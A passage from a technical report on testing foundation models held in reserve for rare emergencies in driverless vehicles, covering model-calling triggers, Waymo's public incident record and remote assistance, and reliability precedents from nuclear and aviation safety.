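| Half | 99% | 75% |
| One in 1,000 | 9% | 0.3% |
| One in 1.2 million | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 390,000 |

About half of the frames in their test footage showed hazards, so the test conditions were close to the first row. The 92% also comes from lenient scoring, which counted an alarm at any point in a hazardous clip as a success. For emergency scenes, which often involve flashing lights, the alarms hardly overlapped with the times when the hazard was present. Greer and colleagues attribute this partly to CLIP processing one frame at a time, so it cannot detect that a light is flashing.

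The burning-pad drone can tolerate frequent false alarms because its model can answer "carry on". But GPT-4 classified 10% of the harmless air-taxi scenes as dangerous. At that rate, 12,000 false alarms for every real emergency would lead to 1,200 needless diversions. The fleet would also call the model about 120,000 times a week instead of ten, so the model would hardly be reserved for emergencies.

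Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring two signs of danger instead of one, but they miss more emergencies. When Greer and colleagues required the general phrase as well as a specific one, the share of normal clips without an alarm rose from 34% to 70%, and the share of hazardous clips with one fell from 96% to 92%. The stricter rule makes more sense when the model is slow and expensive, and less when a missed hazard could kill someone.

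### What each kind of trigger misses

AESOP's detector measures distance from past experience, so it can miss dangers that look familiar. A ball rolling out between parked cars looks ordinary, but a child may be running after it. A trigger that compares objects one at a time would also miss a person on a ladder, because people and ladders are each familiar. Comparing whole scenes works better, but only if the combination changes the embedding enough to cross the threshold.

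Software can also fail on familiar inputs. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a sign detector whose training settings produced the best overall score but left it unable to recognise one particular sign. The sign is not unusual, so a trigger designed to detect unusual scenes is unlikely to raise an alarm.

Another approach is to call a language-capable model when the fast planner's confidence is low. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2026) describes driving systems that do this, such as FASIONAD. This can catch a familiar scene in which the planner can't choose between overtaking and waiting, but it misses cases where the planner is confident and wrong. The burning-pad drone's planner, for example, is confident in its path to the pad because its calculations don't include fire. Guo and Su point out that such a trigger depends on how well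 the planner's confidence matches its accuracy, which is hardest to check in rare situations.

A trigger can instead estimate how difficult the scene is. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLMPlanner*, tried two ways of sorting scenes into five levels of difficulty. One adds up factors such as the number of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, the car's speed and the distance to the next junction. The other is a small neural network trained on about 5,000 sets of camera images that Gemini had graded. In both versions, the level determines how long the car waits between calls. But a simple scene can still be deadly. Open water with one small flag would get a low difficulty score, even if there are divers under the flag.

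The most direct approach is to predict whether calling the model will help. In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a driving model that can either write out its reasoning before acting or act at once. They ran it both ways several times on the 220 routes of a simulated driving benchmark. Writing out the reasoning clearly helped on 14.5% of routes and clearly hurt on 23.6%. They then trained a small network to predict from the model's internal state whether reasoning would help. This raised the share of routes completed successfully from 67.3% to 76.2%, close to the 78.4% possible by picking the better mode for each route in hindsight.

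This kind of trigger is specific to one model. When Ling and colleagues gave their model a trigger trained for a different one, the model succeeded on 71.6% of routes. The other model, using the trigger trained for theirs, did no better than when it reasoned all the time. An operator who updates a reserve model may therefore have to retrain and retest the trigger. The trigger also has to learn from cases where calling the model helped, and real emergencies provide very few of them.

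Because these triggers miss different emergencies, a vehicle could use several and call the model when any of them raises an alarm. This would catch more emergencies but also cause more false alarms. *Risk-Adaptive Edge–Cloud Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that uses the same onboard evidence to decide when to ask a remote model and to start a cautious response locally, without waiting for the model's answer.

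### ASSCG and the option to ignore advice

Ang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ASSCG*, ran the most detailed of these experiments. They added a learned trigger to AsyncDriver, a system in which a fast planner updates the car's path ten times a second with guidance from a 13-billion-parameter language model. At each step, the trigger picks one of three actions:

- query the language model for new guidance
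- reuse the last guidance
- ignore the guidance and leave the fast planner to drive alone

The trigger decides when to call the model based on the current scene, the similarity between the scene and the last guidance, and the time since the last query. The team ran each training scene at seven fixed calling rates and once without the model, then trained the trigger to imitate whichever run scored best. A second training stage rewarded good driving and applied a small penalty for each query. The rest of the system stayed frozen, so any improvement had to come from better use of the same model.

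The main test used simulated traffic that reacts to the car. It covered 14 types of situation, with scenes chosen because an earlier planner had done badly on them. The score, out of 100, combines progress, safety margins, speed and comfort, but a scene scores zero if the car is at fault in a serious collision.

| Calling policy | Score | Average delay per step |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 62.05 | not reported |
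| Random actions, in the same proportions as ASSCG | 62.79 | not reported |
| Every fifth step | 64.27 | 0.32 seconds |
| Every step | 65.00 | 0.80 seconds |
| ASSCG without the "ignore" option | 66.71 | not reported |
| ASSCG | 67.28 | 0.32 seconds |

ASSCG queried the model on about 19% of steps and scored three points more than calling it on every fifth step, which is almost the same rate. The timing of the calls therefore mattered as well as their number. Choosing actions at random in the same proportions as ASSCG was barely better than never calling the model.

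Ang and colleagues use the term *failure interval* for a period in which calling the model makes driving worse than not calling it. In one scene, the car only had to drive straight, but the version that queried the model at every step crashed. ASSCG queried it three times in about 15 seconds and avoided the crash. The team identified a failure interval from 2.5 to 4 seconds into the scene. They suggest that bad advice typically comes from misjudged distances, invented details where something blocks the view, or misread local rules.

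ASSCG ignored the guidance on 12% of steps, and did so at least once in 45% of scenes. Removing the option to ignore guidance lowered ASSCG's score by 0.57 points, a quarter of its advantage over constant calling. The effect on collisions was smaller than the effect on overall scores. On the collision part of the score, never calling got 86.02, constant calling 85.13 and ASSCG 86.99. The gap between ASSCG and never calling is equivalent to about three serious collisions in a test of about 280 scenes.

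The team also looked for the best fixed rate for each type of situation. Calling the model at every step was best for starting a right turn, every tenth step for changing lanes, and every fiftieth for driving straight through traffic lights. Never calling it was best for hard cornering. Using the best rate for each type would give an average score of about 66.6 if all types count equally, which is most of the way from the score for constant calling to the score for ASSCG.

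These best rates are less certain than they look, because the team picked each one from eight options using about 20 scenes, and some will have won by luck. For hard cornering, never calling the model scored only 0.13 points higher than calling it constantly. In another comparison in the paper, the fast planner without the model scores 49.03 rather than 63.02 on the same scene type, perhaps because it was trained differently. The evidence that model advice sometimes hurts is much stronger than the evidence that cornering is where to do without it.

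### Results from other systems

Calling the model selectively has not always beaten calling it constantly. The scores in this table come from different tests, so only scores in the same row can be compared.

| System | Never calling | Calling at every step | Best selective policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ang and colleagues | 62.05 | 65.00 | 67.28, calling on 19% of steps |
| Tang and colleagues | 76.22 | 76.54 | 76.50, calling on 3% of steps |
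| Aghajanzadeh, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT* | 95.97 | 96.06 | 97.03, calling on 50% of steps |

Tang and colleagues tried several selective rules, but none beat calling the model constantly, and four of the six settings scored below never calling it. But all the scores lie within 0.54 points of one another, so the test hardly distinguishes between the policies. The test was also open-loop, meaning that it compared the planned path with a human driver's without testing what would happen if the car followed its plan. The best rule came within 0.04 points of constant calling with about one twenty-ninth of the calls, which is a good result if the aim is to save computing.

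Aghajanzadeh and colleagues called a very small language model at a fixed rate, on every second step. They chose that rate using the same benchmark on which they report results, so they treat the gain as only indicative. Most of the gain came from situations that require negotiation with other drivers. On 15 routes with unprotected left turns, the score rose from 84.5 to 96.9. They left adaptive triggers for later work because a trigger can itself fail, which could have obscured the effect they wanted to measure.

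In *AdaDrive*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that calling the language model more often generally improved driving. In training, their system predicts a path with and without the model, and it learns to call when the model reduces the error by more than a set margin. On short routes, it called the model on an average of 28% of steps and drove about as well as when it called at every step. Choosing when to call mainly saves time if the model nearly always helps, but it can also improve the driving if the model often hurts, as the one Ling and colleagues tested did.

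### From difficult driving to emergencies

Zhang and colleagues describe their model as active only in emergencies, but the calls in their examples cluster at turns and junctions. The other systems also call their models during difficult driving, and they do so often. ASSCG queries its model about twice a second, while a vehicle in the example fleet would go 3,300 hours between emergencies.

The calling rates and scores therefore provide little evidence about a reserve model. The failure intervals are more relevant, because they show that a trigger can correctly identify a difficult scene and still make things worse by calling the model. A reserve system needs a way to reject the model's advice, and engineers need to test the trigger and the model together. Delay also matters. When Ang and colleagues delayed every answer by 0.3 seconds, the score fell by about half a point. The emergency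 models in the drone and harbour tests took several seconds or more to answer.

ASSCG's training method is hard to transfer to real emergencies. ASSCG learned from 840 scenes that the team could replay with and without the model. A real emergency happens once, with one response, so the comparison has to be simulated, and the trigger may learn the simulator's mistakes.

### Calling the model more often to collect evidence

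If a reserve model produces too few records, an operator could call it more often than necessary. If the example fleet adds 990 routine calls a week to its ten emergencies, it will have about 3,000 calls after three weeks. If none fails, the formula for failure-free demands gives an overall failure probability below 0.1%.

But only about 30 of those 3,000 calls were emergencies. A model that never fails on routine calls but fails on 10% of emergencies has an overall failure rate of 0.1%, which the record can barely rule out. Thirty emergencies without a failure would give the same 10% limit on their own, so the 2,970 routine calls add no evidence about how the model handles emergencies.

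Clean routine calls would be much stronger evidence if someone could show how the model's failure rate on them relates to its failure rate in emergencies. If the model were at most ten times as likely to fail in an emergency as on a routine call, the clean routine calls would limit its emergency failure rate to about 1%. But measuring that ratio requires emergencies, and the ratio could be very large. In the cockpit tests, GPT-5.6-sol always handled an engine fire correctly in one aircraft and almost never in the other. An assessor therefore has little reason to expect results from routine calls to transfer to an engine fire, since they transferred so badly from one engine fire to another.

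Routine calls are more useful for finding faults unrelated to the scene, such as an expired password, that would also make an emergency call fail. But shadow mode can find those faults without letting the model control anything. Live calls also show what happens when the vehicle follows the model's advice, but mostly in situations where almost any sensible advice would work.

Routine calls also create risk. If the model were called 1,000 times per million miles of routine driving, and one call in 10,000 led to a mistake that causes a crash, those calls would cause 0.1 crashes per million miles. That is as many as all routine driving causes in the earlier worked example, and it would cancel a third of the model's advantage over the fixed stop.

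Random extra calls are also a poor way to find missed emergencies. If the trigger misses one emergency in ten, there is one missed emergency in every 12 million ten-second stretches. At a thousand random checks a week, it would take about 230 years to find one.

Lowering the trigger's threshold is more promising, because the extra calls then come from mildly abnormal situations, such as smoke on the verge or a stalled lorry with people standing around it. These are more like emergencies than an empty road is, and the lower threshold will also catch some emergencies that the trigger would otherwise miss. The operator still has to count the mild cases separately, or a long run of success with stalled lorries will be mistaken for evidence that the model can handle a fire.

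## What driverless fleets show about rare situations

Robotaxis already encounter smoke, stalled lorries and dead traffic lights on public roads, so the doubts about simulated emergencies don't apply to their records. Most of the public evidence concerns Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo isn't known to keep a foundation model in reserve for emergencies, but its cars request human help in uncertain situations, and regulators have published a good deal about rare situations that went badly.

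### Where Waymo's foundation model sits

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a system with two components that interpret the scene. The fast one combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser sensor) to track objects. The slower one is a vision-language model, which Waymo trained using its own driving data and Google's Gemini. Both feed a third component, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. A separate validation layer checks the path.

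Waymo gives a vehicle on fire as its example of a scene that needs the vision-language model. The lane beside the vehicle may be physically clear, so software that looks only for free space would drive past. The model can add a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. The designers of the harbour vessel wanted a model for much the same reason, but their model picks the path itself. Waymo's model supplies one input to the software that picks the path. In its account of lessons from 200 million miles, Waymo calls these inputs "hints". It considers such models too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space on their own.

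The validation layer tests each path against physical limits and traffic laws. Like the harbour vessel's path check, it may therefore not help if the model misses the fire.

Neither account explains when the vision-language model runs. A diagram in Waymo's conference slides shows the model's output and the fast component's output both going to the path-generating component, but it shows no trigger. The model could run constantly at a slower pace, or only in some scenes. Waymo has a long record of the model's behaviour if it runs on every trip, though mostly in ordinary traffic, and a short record if it runs only in rare scenes.

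Waymo's full-size models are too big for a car, so it trains smaller ones to imitate them and gives the onboard system the same overall structure. Waymo doesn't state the size or speed of the onboard vision-language model. It is also unclear when that model entered service. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported only that Waymo had researched how to include models like Gemini.

Other operators do not seem to have published a closer match. The Zoox and Mobileye methods described earlier use AI models to choose tests or diagnose failures, not to take over a car in an emergency.

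### What a good safety record leaves open

According to Waymo's slides, its cars drove more than 170 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025, and had 82% to 92% fewer crashes than an average human driver would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The reduction depends on whether the count covers crashes that set off an airbag, injured anyone, or caused a serious injury or worse. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company put the reduction in serious crashes at 95%. CleanTechnica gives a more recent total of 270 million miles.

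These large differences are in outcomes common enough to compare, but deaths are much rarer. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 270 million miles of human driving would involve about three deaths. Even with no deaths, a record of that length would fall just short of the 275 million miles they calculated.

A low crash rate can also hide a situation that the fleet always handles badly. As an invented example, suppose human drivers would have had 270 injury crashes over those 270 million miles and the robotaxis had 54, or 80% fewer. Now add a kind of emergency that arises once every ten million miles. The fleet mishandles it all 27 times, and one mistake in ten injures someone. The total rises to about 57 injury crashes, which is still 79% fewer than human drivers would have had.

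The other 24 or so mistakes don't appear in the crash figures because nobody was hurt. Most of Waymo's known failures in rare situations were like this. Robotaxis drove past stopped school buses and into closed motorway lanes without hitting anyone, but that is little evidence of what will happen when a child or a road worker is in the way.

A Waymo spokesperson quoted by Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, attributes the advantage to fewer crashes of the types caused by human impairment, distraction or error. Not being drunk or distracted helps a computer on every trip, but it gives no particular help in deciding what a police officer's wave means.

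Some emergency scenes are common enough for a fleet to learn a lot about them. Waymo (2023) reported meeting an active emergency vehicle about once every 100 miles. At that rate, 270 million miles would include 2.7 million such encounters, far more than any of the experiments with reserve models could offer. Waymo can therefore measure well how its robotaxis give way to an ambulance with its siren on, but it has far fewer chances to measure how they respond when an ambulance needs one to move during a citywide power cut.

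### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a blackout that cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car sends a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the reply. This is *remote assistance*, in which staff answer an automated vehicle's queries or give it guidance.

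Waymo (2026) gave its account of the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, after first withholding the numbers as a trade secret. The city's emergency services gave theirs in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The two accounts are fairly consistent.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo detects the first dark signals, and its cars cross them without notable trouble |
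| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to depots because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
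| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of trouble than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the state's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff or first responders had to retrieve it in the rest. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals. Its figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis is the number of stops, and one car can stop several times.

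Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo may count a crossing as successful even if the car blocked the junction for ten minutes before driving on. The 1,593 stops don't give a failure rate for dark signals either, because some had other causes, such as traffic jams, and Waymo hasn't said how many.

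The city recorded 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymos blocked public transport. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. The city's figures come from calls and staff reports, so they leave out anything nobody had time to record.

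The same staff had apparently coped with smaller outages. A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how a system that works well on other days can fail so quickly. Ten assistants who each need 30 seconds per question can answer 20 questions a minute. If cars send ten questions a minute, independently of one another, the staff will receive more than 20 in a minute about once every ten hours, and the backlog will clear almost immediately. If a power cut raises the rate to 30 a minute, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a question will wait 15 minutes.

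Cars waiting for help don't send new requests, so a real queue would eventually grow more slowly. But they also block other cars, and Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were in each other's way. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if remote assistance treats each car as a separate problem.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. On that reading, each car did what its designers intended, and the harm came from hundreds of cars doing it at once. A test of one car at one dark traffic signal, with an assistant ready to answer, would probably have found nothing wrong.

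A foundation model replacing the assistants might have answered all the cars' questions at once. It would still have needed enough computing capacity for the surge, and a connection if it ran in the cloud. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. A model running in each car would avoid the queue and the network, but if it misjudged dark junctions, it could send every car forward at the wrong moment. By comparison, a Waymo car whose question went unanswered usually obstructed traffic.

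Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there account for the outage and send fewer requests. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks. Suppose cars send requests at 1,000 dark junctions and would have wrongly gone ahead at five of them. If assistants catch four of those five errors, dropping the requests avoids up to 1,000 waits but adds four dangerous crossings. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often assistants overrule the cars, which Waymo's filing doesn't report.

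### School buses

School buses, unlike power cuts, are common. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars often stopped correctly and then set off again too soon.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to the road-safety agency NHTSA, traces this to two features that worked badly together. The software was already designed to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August then changed how it predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on to clear the way.

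The first known case happened on 22 September, although Waymo recognised it only later. The company found the cause in October and updated the cars between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and the report links the fault to 12 citations and no collisions. Miles driven before the August release couldn't have revealed the problem, even though one of the two features was already present. This is an example of why an update makes an operating record less useful.

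The update doesn't seem to have been enough. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* article about an Austin school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train the cars to stop for its buses.

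Koopman speculates that the difficulty comes from end-to-end learning, in which a single network learns to turn sensor data into driving decisions, so engineers can't easily tell which new examples will correct a fault. Waymo's design fits this explanation only partly. The company rejects pure end-to-end driving and keeps explicit records of objects that other software can check, but it trains the connected parts of its foundation model together. A correction in one place could therefore change behaviour elsewhere, although no public evidence shows that this happened with the buses.

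A reserve model would have helped here only if a trigger had called it. A trigger that detects unfamiliar scenes probably would not have fired, because the car had recognised the bus and stopped. A trigger based on low confidence might not have fired either, because the software had a plausible basis for moving.

Calculating a failure rate from the citations requires knowing how many buses the cars waited for correctly. Waymo's safety board compared the problem with how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the recall report gives neither rate.

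### Floods, closed lanes and police officers

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. The cockpit and harbour experiments showed a similar gap between recognising a danger and responding well to it.

Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its fleet of 3,791 vehicles off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. This is a sensible way to protect passengers, but it also means the cars will meet fewer floods, so a later fall in flood incidents won't show that they have become better at handling them.

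Motorway construction zones caused more trouble. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one incident in Phoenix on 11 April and five more on 19 April, in which cars passed signs for closed ramps and entered planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo found that the software had either failed to recognise the roadworks or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The company restricted motorway driving, updated the software and resumed on 25 June.

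Rivers reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo released another update on 6 November, and three days later three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's motorways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard". Waymo then stopped motorway driving throughout the United States and recalled 4,488 vehicles while it worked on a remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents.

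Many of these failures came in groups: five in one day in Phoenix, seven in one day in the Bay Area and three on 9 November. The cars run the same software, so an assessor shouldn't count those 15 entries as independent trials.

On 6 November a Waymo also met a *traffic break*, in which police cars slow or hold the traffic behind them so that crews can clear the road ahead. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes how the car edged towards a gap near the patrol cars before officers closed the gap. No sign or map would have shown the car what to do. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls finding a first traffic break confusing but staying behind the police because they were obviously not inviting anyone to pass.

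Waymo announced a separate recall the same month for junctions where officers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Three months earlier, Waymo had used a police officer's hand signals at a crash site as its example of what a vision-language model is good for. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the model was involved in the car's decision.

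The same problem affects nearly all these cases.

| Event | Cause given publicly | Part played by the vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Power cut, December 2025 | Slow answers from human staff | None in the slow answers; unknown in the cars' decisions to ask |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | New predictions of other road users, combined with a rule about not blocking buses | Unknown; the recall report doesn't mention one |
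| Flood, April 2026 | Car slowed for the water but did not stop | Unknown; the recall report doesn't mention one |
| Closed motorway lanes, April and May 2026 | Software missed the closure or gave other hazards priority | Unknown; the recall report doesn't mention one |
| Closed motorway lanes, autumn 2026 | Failure to recognise and avoid closed lanes | Unknown |
| Police traffic break, November 2026 | None given | Unknown |
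| Officer directing traffic, recalled November 2026 | Car lost sight of the officer | Unknown |

"Unknown" means that the model may or may not have been involved. If it was running, its output went into the component that predicts other vehicles and generates the path, so it could have influenced any of these decisions. In the flood, for instance, the model's assessment of the water might have been wrong, which would be evidence against relying on such a model. Its output might have correctly identified the hazard but had too little effect on the path, which would be an argument for giving the model more authority. Or the model might never have run, in which case the trigger would need to be examined. An investigator could distinguish these cases using a log of when the model ran, what it returned and whether the car's path changed.

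### People held in reserve

Remote assistance is already a form of emergency-only delegation, with a person instead of a foundation model. Software drives until it is uncertain, then requests help from someone with broader knowledge of the world. Koopman argues that robotaxis can't currently operate safely in general use without remote assistance, and gives four conditions for it to work.

The car has to detect when it needs help. This is difficult because machine-learning software tends to be too confident in situations it wasn't trained for. In Phoenix, the cars didn't recognise the closure signs, so they drove past them without requesting help, and having more staff to answer requests would not have changed that.

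The assistant also has to understand the situation, and a live picture may not be enough. Koopman gives the example of a "road closed" sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile back. Someone who sees only the empty road ahead might tell the car to continue.

Remote assistants need enough time and control to fix a problem. Koopman expects them to take tens of seconds or longer to make sense of a complicated scene, while traffic keeps moving. Some companies' policies may prevent staff from moving a car remotely. On the evening of the power cut, the assistants ran out of time because too many cars needed help.

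Finally, assistants have to make few dangerous mistakes, because the car often can't correct them. If the car isn't sure whether a light is red and the assistant wrongly says it is green, the car may drive into crossing traffic.

Replacing the person with a foundation model held in reserve could shorten the wait, but the car would still have to recognise that it needed help, and the model would still need the information on the sign from a quarter of a mile back.

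Koopman's view that remote assistants do safety-critical work fits the events of that evening better than Waymo's account, which gives them a smaller role. Waymo describes the questions about dark signals as confirmation checks, which it introduced out of caution in its early days. Its filing adds that, without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain that the car needed the help it received. That may be true of help in judging the junction, but the cars waited at dark signals until someone answered, so in practice they needed an answer to move.

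There is little public evidence on how well assistants perform. Waymo's filing describes the usual response as prompt and the response during the power cut as slower than typical, but gives no time for either. SFCTA reports that at a city hearing in March 2026 the company declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to vehicles or how long disabled cars had blocked traffic. The 53-minute call was to the hotline for emergency services, so it doesn't show how quickly staff answer the cars. Neither the filing nor the report of the hearing gives an error rate. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a failure probability per demand for the human version of this design, and have no baseline for judging a model that might replace the assistants.

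California has since given emergency officials another way to clear the streets that doesn't depend on a car requesting help. Under rules the state adopted in April 2026, they can electronically order a company's fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. During the power cut, the city had sent messages asking driverless cars to stay away from a building fire, but a Waymo still blocked a fire crew nearby. The order will be useful only if the cars can carry it out when the lights and phone networks are down.

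Remote assistance could also supply a large number of real requests for help, which reserve models lack most. If an operator stores the footage with each question and answer, engineers can run a foundation model on thousands of these requests in shadow mode and examine every disagreement with the assistants' answers. The assistants will sometimes be wrong, so someone has to check the answers against what happened next. The collection would also contain only situations in which a car asked for help, so the Phoenix closures would be missing unless engineers searched for them separately.

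## Earlier systems and people kept in reserve for emergencies

Chemical plants, nuclear reactors and aircraft have long relied on safety systems that may go unused for years before their first emergency. Regulators have approved many of these systems, so rare use alone doesn't make a system untestable. But those approvals depended on features that a foundation model may lack.

### Targets for systems that wait years to act

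IEC 61508 is an international standard for safety systems that use electronics or software. It classifies a safety function as *low-demand mode* if it has to act no more than once a year, as with a valve that stops a chemical tank from overfilling. The target for these functions is an average probability of failure per demand, while functions that act more often have a target per hour. The testing company Intertek (2026) lists the standard's four bands, called safety integrity levels. The last column is calculated with the formula for failure-free demands.

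| Safety integrity level | Average failure probability per demand | Clean demands needed to show that a function is below the band's upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 29 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 299 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 29,956 |

A private car that travels 12,000 miles a year and calls its model at the same rate per mile as the example fleet would make a call about once every eight years, which is well within low-demand mode.

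A plant with one demand a year would need three centuries to reach level 2 by counting. Industry relies instead on rules for design and on *proof tests*, in which staff operate the function on purpose to find hidden faults. A jammed valve looks the same as a working one until somebody tries to close it. As HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains, the chance of such a fault grows until a test reveals it. HSE is Britain's workplace safety regulator. If dangerous faults arise at a rate *λ* and staff test at intervals of *T*, the chance of a hidden fault is zero just after a test and about *λT* just before the next. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* therefore gives the average failure probability per demand as

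PFD = *λT*/2

Suppose a valve jams once a century on average. With a test every year, it will fail on 0.5% of demands, which is level 2. Monthly tests bring this down to 0.04%, or level 3, while a test every four years gives 2%, or level 1. An incomplete test is much less effective. If the yearly test can detect only nine-tenths of the possible faults, the chance that the valve has one of the others grows for as long as it is in service. Over 20 years, the valve will fail on an average of about 1.5% of demands.

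Proof testing works for valves because they corrode. But a design error in software is there from the first day, so a test that missed it last year will miss it again this year. For a foundation model, a monthly proof test could find a dirty camera, a failed network connection or an unannounced change by the supplier. It would not show that the model fails to recognise a type of fire unless the test included that type.

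### The reactor software at Sizewell B

Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast, was the first British nuclear reactor to use a computer for its primary safety system. The system shuts the reactor down if measurements such as neutron flux and control-rod positions go outside set limits. According to Betts and Welbourne (1992), four separate channels check the measurements, and any two can order a shutdown. The program was over 100,000 lines long. Virus Bulletin (1993) reported that it was stored in read-only memory, so operators could adjust calibrations but not add code.

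A second protection system used no computers. According to Hansard (1989), a minister told Parliament that the computer would guard against all faults and the second system only against the more likely ones. Welbourne explains why both were needed in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*. Regulators typically wanted releases of radioactivity to happen less than once in a million years, and some faults could happen ten times a year. Protection against those faults had to fail no more than once in ten million demands, but engineers couldn't justify claiming that any single system would fail less often than about once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. A single system can be enough for rarer faults. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 years and the computer fails on one demand in 1,000, the two will coincide once in a million years.

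Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reported a target of one failure in 10,000 demands for the Sizewell software, and the regulator accepted one in 1,000. Engineers could not wait for real reactor accidents to check either figure, so they simulated them. In *random trajectory testing*, a computer randomly generates the course of an accident as a set of plant measurements that change over time. Equipment called a test harness feeds these measurements to the protection system, and engineers check whether the system responds correctly. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes a programme of such tests on a representative set of the equipment, with a harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates.

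Welbourne reports that engineers at Darlington in Canada demonstrated about 10,000 successful shutdowns, but doesn't give the number of tests at Sizewell B. 10,000 tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.03%. Darlington had two computer systems, each with a claimed failure probability of about 0.01%, so the limit shown by testing alone was about three times higher than the claim.

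The rest of the evidence came from examining how engineers had built the software. At Sizewell B, reviewers analysed the code, traced each requirement to the part of the program that implemented it, and checked that the machine code matched what the programmers had written. This work and the tests together took about 250 person-years. British nuclear regulation still divides the evidence into two "legs", which Kuball (2024), of the energy company EDF, describes as excellence in production and independent confidence-building. Random tests belong to the second leg.

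Critics doubted that this was enough. The Independent reported that the British Computer Society had written to the nuclear inspectorate, saying that it was unsatisfactory to depend on every item in a program of that length and that it wanted a stronger non-computer backup. Some of the government's own safety advisers also worried about undetected design faults. The inspectorate replied that its assessment was already addressing every safety issue in the letter, according to Hansard (1993), and the operator saw no need for changes. The inspectorate could stop the project, and Hansard (1990) records that it would not allow fuel into the reactor until it had approved the safety case for the complete protection system.

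The argument was mostly about the software's complexity, and hardly about how rarely it would act. Engineers have since used random tests on other reactor software, including 395 at the Dungeness B power station. There were no failures, which gave 98% confidence that the failure probability was below 1%. According to a case study in REF 2021, Britain's assessment of university research, the difficulties were in modelling reactor accidents and sampling them randomly. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, also wants engineers to run confidence-building tests on the final version of the software, which is hard to do for a model that changes twice a year.

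### Collision avoidance and simulated encounters

Airliners carry a system called TCAS that tracks nearby aircraft by radio and orders the pilots to climb or descend if a collision seems close. Real collision courses are too rare for researchers to judge from flight records how well TCAS works, so they test it on an *encounter model*, a statistical description of how aircraft fly when they come near each other.

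Kochenderfer, Edwards and colleagues (2010), in *Airspace Encounter Models for Estimating Collision Risk*, describe models that MIT Lincoln Laboratory built from a large collection of American radar recordings. From the recorded tracks, the models learn how often aircraft fly at each speed, climb rate and turn rate, and how these change from moment to moment. A computer then draws pairs of flight paths that pass close together. It simulates each pair with and without the avoidance system, and counts how often the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The main result is the *risk ratio*:

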